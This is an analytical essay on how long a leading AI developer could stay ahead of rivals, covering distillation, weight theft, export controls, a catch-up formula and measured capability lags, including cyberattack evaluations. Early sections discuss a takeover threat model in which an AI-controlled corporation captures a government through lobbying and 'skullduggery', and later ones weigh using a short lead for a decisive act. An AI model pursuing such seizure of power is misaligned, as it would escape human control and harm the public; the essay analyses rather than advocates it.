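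No company is clearly this far ahead of the field. The best available proxy is each company's share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, guessed in *Why America Wins* that the leading American company might have 15% to 20% in 2026 and 2027.

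These figures could understate a company's share of frontier research. Much of the world's AI computing power serves customers or runs ordinary business software, so a company with 15% of the chips might do 30% of the frontier research. They could also overstate it, since OpenAI's total includes the chips that serve its own customers. Epoch AI found that the top developers were adding computing power faster than the world as a whole and could hold a much larger share of it within a few years.

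### Why Christiano thought a company would fail

Christiano agreed with part of Kokotajlo's conclusion. He wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. But he did not think a company could do it. He thought AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy and data, which all cost money, and much less on a few brilliant people talking to each other. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and Christiano would call a project that large a coalition of states.

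Kokotajlo replied in the review that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a corporation that takes over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by its technology, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than through war. He usually assumed that AI systems had already taken over the corporation.

This answers Christiano's point about size, but it means that most of the evidence in the 2019 essay no longer applies. Steamships and fighter planes show how much a lead helps when two armed forces fight, but not how far ahead a company has to be to capture a government, or whether a lead over other AI developers is what it needs. A company with a small lead over its competitors might succeed if officials have no good defence against its methods, and one with a large lead might fail because the government can use the competitors' systems to protect itself.

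### Hoarding an innovation or selling it

Christiano also objected that hoarding inventions is expensive. Companies sell access to their inventions to fund the next ones. They also buy access to inventions that other companies keep private, a trade the 2019 model left out. A project that sells nothing has less money for chips and can buy less from others, so it should fall behind projects that trade. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies regularly go years without a profit. He pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind had never made one and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

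DeepMind's example, however, is weak evidence about a fast takeoff. Christiano noted that ambitious AI projects of the time sold nothing because they had little of value to sell. Once AI makes the economy grow very quickly, a fixed budget buys a smaller share of the world's research every year. If a hoarder starts with 30% of all AI spending and total spending doubles annually, the same budget is less than 4% of the total after three years. Kokotajlo came to accept that investors rich enough to fund a leading project one year might be far too poor the next. He thought a government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and giving the money to a project that kept its discoveries secret. This is another reason to take the argument more seriously for states than for companies.

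A company can also sell the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The leading AI developers now do this, so the choice between hoarding and selling is much less stark than it looked in 2019. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing power to both revenue and outside funding. Both companies also rent nearly all their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, so a company that stopped selling would need another way to pay the rent.

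AI developers are publishing less of their research. In Heath (2026), *The AI frontier is closing*, researchers at a San Francisco meeting worry that too much talent, computing power and data is gathering in a few closed laboratories. Developers have reason to be wary of openness, because publishing can help a competitor. According to an article in Lawfare, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If every developer keeps its research private, a larger share of each one's progress comes from its own work, and leads in time shrink less as progress speeds up.

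Selling access to a system still helps rivals, because it allows distillation and shows them that such a system is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how, after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training. Kokotajlo expects the leader to respond by selling its second-best system and keeping the best for itself. But the leader can't do this for long without losing customers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the other developers three to nine months behind. If the leader holds a system back for longer than that, a rival may be selling something better than the leader's product.

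### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo still holds that leaks and copying may not speed up as much as research does. Leaks come from people, and stealing secrets requires people to work their way into a rival organisation. He argued in 2019 that even if AI makes discoveries 100 times faster, spies and disgruntled employees will not become 100 times as productive.

If rivals take two years to copy each of the leader's discoveries, a leader that makes 30 discoveries a year has 60 that nobody else can use. At 300 a year, it has 600 and is still two years ahead. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the leader has only 60 again, and its lead shrinks to about ten weeks. Slow copying also helps much less if the leader produces only a tenth of the discoveries it uses. Of 300 new discoveries a year, only 30 are then secret, so even a two-year delay leaves it with 60.

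Tom Davidson challenged the claim in the discussion of his post for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Someone copying a product starts with more clues than its inventor had. Davidson saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, and thought that selling and publishing probably spread more knowledge than spies do. Kokotajlo, unlike Davidson, had assumed that the rival's engineers were humans without comparable AI, who would need months or years to take a product apart. He agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as research if both sides had equally good AI.

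The answer therefore depends on how good the follower's AI is. Kokotajlo estimated that when the leader in *AI 2027* is making algorithmic progress at 100 times the normal rate, the AI of a project six months behind is not yet as good as the best human researchers. That project could copy advances faster than people can, but much more slowly than the leader makes them. He compared a six-month lead at that pace to fifty years of ordinary military progress. Davidson accepted that a follower might well fail to keep up in such a scenario, but pointed out that its AI would roughly equal the leader's once the explosion slowed. If the leader still needed years to build factories and robots, the follower could catch up in that time.

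Slower copying would hurt followers most if they depend heavily on the leader's work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

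## How followers catch up, and how long it takes

It is hard to measure how much followers depend on the leader, partly because knowledge reaches them through several channels at once and they also make discoveries of their own. A leader can slow some of these channels much more easily than others.

### Publication and open weights

In 2023, 65.7% of new foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, were open source, up from 44.4% a year earlier. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites these figures as one reason to expect that no lead in AI will last. But a count of all models is weak evidence about the best ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that most of the top American models are closed, so customers must pay for access and never see the weights.

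Chinese developers now do much of the open publishing. Many release a model's weights with a detailed technical report, and Chan says that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This openness helps followers learn from each other. For example, DeepSeek designed a version of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to each other, that needs less computation, and its Chinese competitor Z.ai adopted it. A weak follower can learn a lot from such papers, but not what only the leader knows. Chinese developers may also be publishing less. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that they seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

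### Staff moves

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Contracts and trade-secret law can stop them from passing on specific secrets, but as Abiri points out, general skill and experience move freely. He cites research showing that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. A recruitment company found that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year.

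These figures show how many people could carry knowledge to a follower, but not how many did. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in San Francisco adds to the leader's research for as long as they stay there. Staff moves could have a large effect, since one experienced person can save a follower months of failed experiments, but there is very little public evidence of how large it is.

### Distillation

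To distil a rival's model, a follower has to send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. If the rival's model also shows its reasoning, the follower can train on that too. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

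By May, the White House had published a memo on the practice, as Anthropic noted in its policy paper. In July, Trump tech official Michael Kratsios made a more specific accusation, alleging that Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, had distilled Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Fable 5, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that building a frontier model in fifteen days would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

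Xia's dates are good evidence that Fable 5 did not supply most of K3's abilities. They don't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in a last stage of training, or that it had distilled older American models before then. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged both in a joint advisory on distillation. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

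The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said that it significantly shortened their timelines, but they didn't say by how much in their summary. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both of those models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year, so the list may be wrong, and at most it can apply to later versions of R1 and V3.

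ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, report that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said that American companies distil models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The legitimacy of distillation does not affect how fast it closes a gap.

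Chinese companies probably distil American models on a large scale, since Anthropic can see its own account records and Chan says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns. There is much less evidence about how much this helps them. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that only distils, because it has nothing left to copy once it draws level, but a company that also does research can keep improving after that point.

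A leader can defend itself against distillation without withholding its best model. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied models perform worse.

### Theft of weights and methods

Theft of a model's weights would be far more damaging than distillation, which American officials often call "stealing". A thief with the weights has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it, while a distiller spends months collecting the model's answers and training on them to get an imperfect copy of what it does. Theft of training methods falls between the two, because the follower skips the research but still has to train the model.

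The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might get it immediately afterwards. The paper suggests that a leader could end up with a larger lead if it slowed down and used the time to improve its security. Slowing down would also leave followers with weaker models to distil in the meantime.

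Abiri lists less dramatic incidents. A hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal AI work in 2023, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March of that year, after which outside developers built many models from it. As far as the public knows, neither incident gave a rival the leading model at the time. But a leader can't conclude much from this record, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. One theft could cut catch-up time from a year to a few days.

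### The follower's own research

Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals, so they have worked especially hard on efficiency. Chan says they build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and that they store numbers less precisely to save memory. Moonshot developed a form of attention that handles up to a million tokens much more efficiently. Chan says American researchers recognise these as real innovations.

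The cost of catching up is hard to estimate. Abiri says DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with $6 million of training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, but adds that full development probably cost much more. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Followers also pay less simply because they start later. Abiri reports that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

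Spending still differs greatly. Chan notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. The difference matters most when the follower has almost caught up, because by then it has copied nearly everything it can and has to find the rest itself.

### A formula for catch-up time

Gan, an economist, turns this into a simple model. Let *G* be the capability gap at the moment the leader halts. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a*. If *g* is the gap still left after *t* months, then

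$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -(a + \delta g), \qquad g(t) = \left(G + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}.$$

The follower catches up when *g* reaches zero. At that moment

$$e^{-\delta T^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \delta G/a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

Suppose that before the leader halted, the follower moved at the same speed as the leader, *a* + δ*G* a month. Its calendar lag was then *L* = *G*/(*a* + δ*G*) months. If it kept that speed after the halt, it would catch up in *L* months. Catching up takes longer, though, because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, and so it slows down.

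Suppose the gap is 100 points, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The follower must have been gaining 16.7 points a month before the halt, since it was six months behind. The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on *u* = δ*G*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt:

$$\frac{T^*}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

This ratio is 2 when *u* is about 3.9. At the start, diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80%, of the follower's progress. It adds 13.3 points a month, while the follower's own research adds 3.4.

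| Months after the leader halts | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. With the gap fixed at 100 points, doubling either δ or *a* cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and halving either raises it to about 16.4.

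These inputs are illustrative. Gan took both from the AI Futures Project, which put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If that guess is right, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of China's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. The project chose a year partly because it thought that much of China's progress came from American models and algorithms. So the 80% is mostly the project's opinion expressed as a number, and shouldn't count as separate evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones.

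The formula also assumes that diffusion is smooth. But a follower might steal a model and close the whole gap at once, or copy quickly until it reaches one secret it can't get or work out. It is plausible that the last part of a gap takes longest to close through distillation, which becomes less useful as the two models become more alike, but this doesn't apply to stolen weights.

A leader may also slow down instead of halting, perhaps because it needs its chips to prepare a decisive action. Gan shows that the leader keeps some lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research, which is 3.4 points a month in the example. If the leader continues at half its old speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 points and the catch-up time towards 6.8 months. The leader would stay ahead but lose almost half the time it had to act before the follower could match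 it.

### Why more chips shorten the chase

The simple formula keeps the follower's research speed fixed, but developers keep buying chips. In Gan's fuller model, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Because research has diminishing returns, this only doubles the follower's research speed each year.

If the leader and the follower both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same. A follower that secretly restarts its research immediately needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it restarts with more chips. Most of this reduction comes from the increase in *a*. Doubling *a* in the simple formula for each year of waiting gives 8.2 and 5.1 months. Gan uses the result to work out how long two countries could maintain an agreement to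 pause.

A follower that copies less would be more dangerous to a paused leader. Gan also calculates how long followers would take to catch up if they were all six months behind but depended on diffusion to different degrees.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
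| 61% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

The first row is Gan's main case, and it may overstate how long the lead lasts. It implies that the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Abiri puts American AI computing power at about ten times China's. If the same ratio applied to research, the follower would have about 32% of the leader's research capacity, which is between the 61% and 41% rows, and would catch up in roughly eight or nine months instead of twelve. National totals are a rough guide to how much computing power any one laboratory uses for research, and Chinese chips may be harder to use well, but a year seems more likely to be too long than too short.

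### Whether export controls can preserve a lead

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Anthropic argues that tighter restrictions could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It considers computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI, because developers need it to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, an advantage in chips should grow into an advantage in algorithms. This depends on experiments being a serious bottleneck, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data.

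Anthropic has fairly strong evidence on chips. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, according to which Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese manufacturers can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic also cites another study's estimate that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

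According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories stay close only because they get around the controls, both by gaining access to American chips and by distillation. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the rules cover selling a chip but not renting it remotely. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic wrote in May.

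Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. If the United States closes the loopholes, China won't have models comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If it doesn't, Chinese models will be only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI by adopting it faster. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in these policies as well as a security argument for them.

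We can use the simple formula to see how hard a 12-month lead would be to get. Suppose the leader keeps its old speed of 16.7 points a month. If it halves the rate of diffusion, the lag gradually doubles from six months to twelve, with half of the increase coming in about the first ten months. If it instead halves the follower's own research, the lag rises only to 6.8 months. Even a follower that did no research would end up 7.5 months behind, because it could still copy.

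On these numbers, stopping distillation and theft would lengthen the lag far more than restricting chips would. But the formula leaves out the computing power that copying requires. Anthropic points out that a laboratory needs a minimum amount to distil effectively, so chip controls would slow diffusion too. The comparison also depends on diffusion supplying 80% of the follower's progress. If it supplied only 40%, halving the follower's own research would raise the lag to 10.5 months.

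Abiri thinks leads will erode whatever governments do. He reports that on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between answers from anonymous models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed while the United States had ten times China's computing power and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. Export controls led Chinese firms to stockpile chips, rent them abroad and learn to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model on H800 chips, which were under export restrictions.

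Abiri's figures stop in early 2025, and a smaller gap in scores doesn't always mean a shorter lag. The convergence also happened while the loopholes were open, so we can't tell from it what would happen if someone closed them. Anthropic's forecast assumes they are closed, which no government has yet managed. Abiri argues mainly against the hope of a durable lead, and concludes that advantages in AI last for months, not decades. Even so, a lead that short could be enough for someone who needs only a few months to do something decisive.

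Chan takes a position between the two, saying that export controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the long run. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, and they aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chips well before the controls and still can't make enough good ones. Both could be right, because Chinese companies can win a large share of their home market while producing very few chips by world standards.

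The near-term effect matters more to a leader that wants an extra year before its rivals catch up. But if AI takes longer to become decisive than the leader expects, the long-term effect matters more, because China might by then have a chip industry that the United States can no longer restrict.

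## Measured gaps between AI developers

How long a leader stays ahead depends partly on the size of its current lead, which several groups have tried to measure since 2025. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models trail by two to ten months, depending on the test and on what counts as catching up. The leading closed developers are usually only weeks apart.

### Lags in days and gaps in points

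A calendar lag is the time since a frontier model first reached the follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it with the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days behind.

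| Model on 3 December 2026 | Score | Gap to the leader | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | none | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 31 points | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 45 points | 177 days |

Ergo's gap in points is about one and a half times Kimi's, but its lag is almost twice as long. The frontier took 84 days in the summer to rise the 14 points from Ergo's level to Kimi's, or six days per point. It rose the next 31 points in 69 days in the autumn, or about two days per point. Converting a gap in points into months therefore requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving at the time.

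A new release can also widen the gap in points suddenly without changing how fast the lag in time grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 169 to 174 when it came out on 9 November. Every follower's gap grew by five points that day, while its lag grew by one day, as it would have without the release.

The lag grows even when no developer releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its score did not change, so 29 days later, on 3 December, it was 93 days behind. If no developer publishes a better open-weight model for 100 days after Kimi's release, the lag will reach 164 days and average 114 over the period. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released. Raschka's release-day lags for other well-known open-weight models are 71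 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

### General ability

Epoch AI has twice used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, to estimate an average lag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores about 130, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight models since January 2023 and measured how many months later the open-weight models reached each score. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as around three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The lag varied a great deal, and it disappeared for a while in the summer of 2024,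 when Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For its second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag between the two dates was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, instead of also accepting scores that were not significantly different.

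The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, since Epoch AI changed its method and four months is well inside the first estimate's interval. The choice between the four-month and six-month figures matters more. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, eight points take almost seven months, which is closer to the stricter six-month figure. The four-month figure is better for judging when two models become hard to tell apart.

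Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar lag, 4.4 months, from METR's data on the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is no lower than Epoch's headline figure. The report also estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can, which might mean twelve hours of work rather than seven.

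According to Epoch AI, American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That average lag is longer than the one for open-weight models over the same years, partly because some of the best open-weight models then were American, such as Meta's. By late 2026 the two comparisons measured largely the same gap, because Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models.

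It is harder to tell whether followers are getting faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. They find that in each era, open-weight models have taken half as long as in the one before to match the era's first closed model.

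This trend rests on only three cases, and the choice of where an era begins affects all of them. It also differs from Epoch's averages because it measures how long followers take to match the first model of a new kind, such as the first reasoning model. By then, the leader has usually released several better ones. So followers can copy each new idea faster and still stay four months behind, if leaders also bring out new ideas faster.

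### Breaking into computers

Cyberattacks are the most obvious way to do damage with a short lead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the newest open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

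The lower end of the July range comes from 70 short problems. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest would suit someone with more than ten years of experience in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

The upper end comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know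 how to break through the next defence or loses track of a long plan.

In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched only older models, so AISI warned that its July figures could not be used to predict how long followers would take to match those two. The next results suggested that followers were getting closer. On the same 32-step attack, NIST, the American standards agency, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

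By December an open-weight model had reached the new level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June in tests on three new networks with stronger security. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was between four and five months. On the same day, the model was only 64 days behind on Raschka's general index. A leader's advantage in hacking can evidently last about twice as long as one in general ability.

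Epoch AI's cyber index gives a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index in October 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

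Timing probably explains much of the difference from AISI's estimate. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, eight weeks before Epoch published its figure. The model's lag would have been four or five months then.

Another way to measure the delay is to time how long other developers take to acquire one particular ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, does this for cyberattacks. It describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. The paper, written five months after Mythos Preview was announced, reports that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and far weaker safeguards. Anthropic was judging a rival to a product it sells, and Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview,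 so the two are not equal. But for someone who fears a particular attack, when a second developer's model can carry it out matters more than an average score.

### Why the measured lag may be wrong

Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public benchmarks. Questions that an evaluator keeps secret are harder to prepare for. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models lagged by about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, public tests understate the gap by almost half.

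The gap measured on private tests may be overstated, however. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Some closed developers have also had more access to supposedly private tests than their rivals.

A small trial of real work supports the view that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as analysing data and designing research. Closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Open-weight models' lag also varies by skill. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites but was well behind Claude Fable 5 on expert knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives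 a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture.

Closed developers also have models that nobody outside can test. Raschka points out that they may have reached a given score privately before they released anything. For example, Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview to find software flaws when the company announced it in April, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but held back the weights until November, and it must have had a working version before that. Release delays probably hide more of the leader's progress than the followers', because leading developers have more reason to hold a model back for safety or commercial gain, but nobody outside the companies knows how much more.

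Evaluators may also miss some of an open-weight model's abilities. AISI made no special effort to tune the models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Anyone with the weights can tune a model later, so its abilities may keep improving after the evaluation ends.

AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but a full attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6. This would narrow the practical gap on tasks where a weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same step.

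Even release dates can be uncertain. Raschka's count implies that Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but the Moonshot employee who defended Kimi K3 against the distillation accusation gave the date as 1 July. The later date would cut Ergo's lag from 177 days to 155. A few weeks make little difference to a six-month lag, but they can change which leading developer appears to be ahead.

### The leading closed developers

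OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures measure how long individual models led. A company's lead can last longer than any of its models' leads, because companies sometimes replace their own leading model with a better one.

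In October 2026, five models from three companies scored within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Three points are less than three months of progress at the average pace since 2024. It wasn't clear which company was first. Bogaart and colleagues describe a new statistical method that gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

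Google's recent scores show how much a measured gap can depend on which models a company has chosen to release. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. Gemini 4 Argon, which went to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, scored nine points higher. At the average pace, nine points represent almost eight months of progress. Google is unlikely to have done that much research in a few weeks, so in September it was probably much closer to the frontier than its public models suggested.

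Then Fable 5.2 put Anthropic five points ahead in November, a gain that would normally have taken the frontier about four months. The usual way of measuring a lag, which looks back for the first frontier model with the same score, is of little use for judging OpenAI's position after that. GPT-6 Astra's 169 had itself been a record, so the search leads to models from the previous few months, including Astra. It is more useful to measure how long Fable 5.2 remains unmatched. On 3 December, after 24 days, it still led Raschka's index, and nobody could know whether a rival would need another week or another four months to match it.

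### From a measured lag to a window

A single company's fastest rival is normally another closed developer, so its window is nearer to seven weeks than to the four months or more that separate open and closed models. The laboratory described earlier needs five months for its plan, and since 2023 only GPT-4 has stayed at the top of Epoch's index for that long.

If the American government took control of all its leading laboratories, they would no longer be rivals, and the window would depend on China. A longer lag, such as the average of seven months or the four to five months in AISI's latest cyber tests, would then be a better starting point for estimating the window's length. The open-weight lag also shows how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available to people who could never have built the model themselves.

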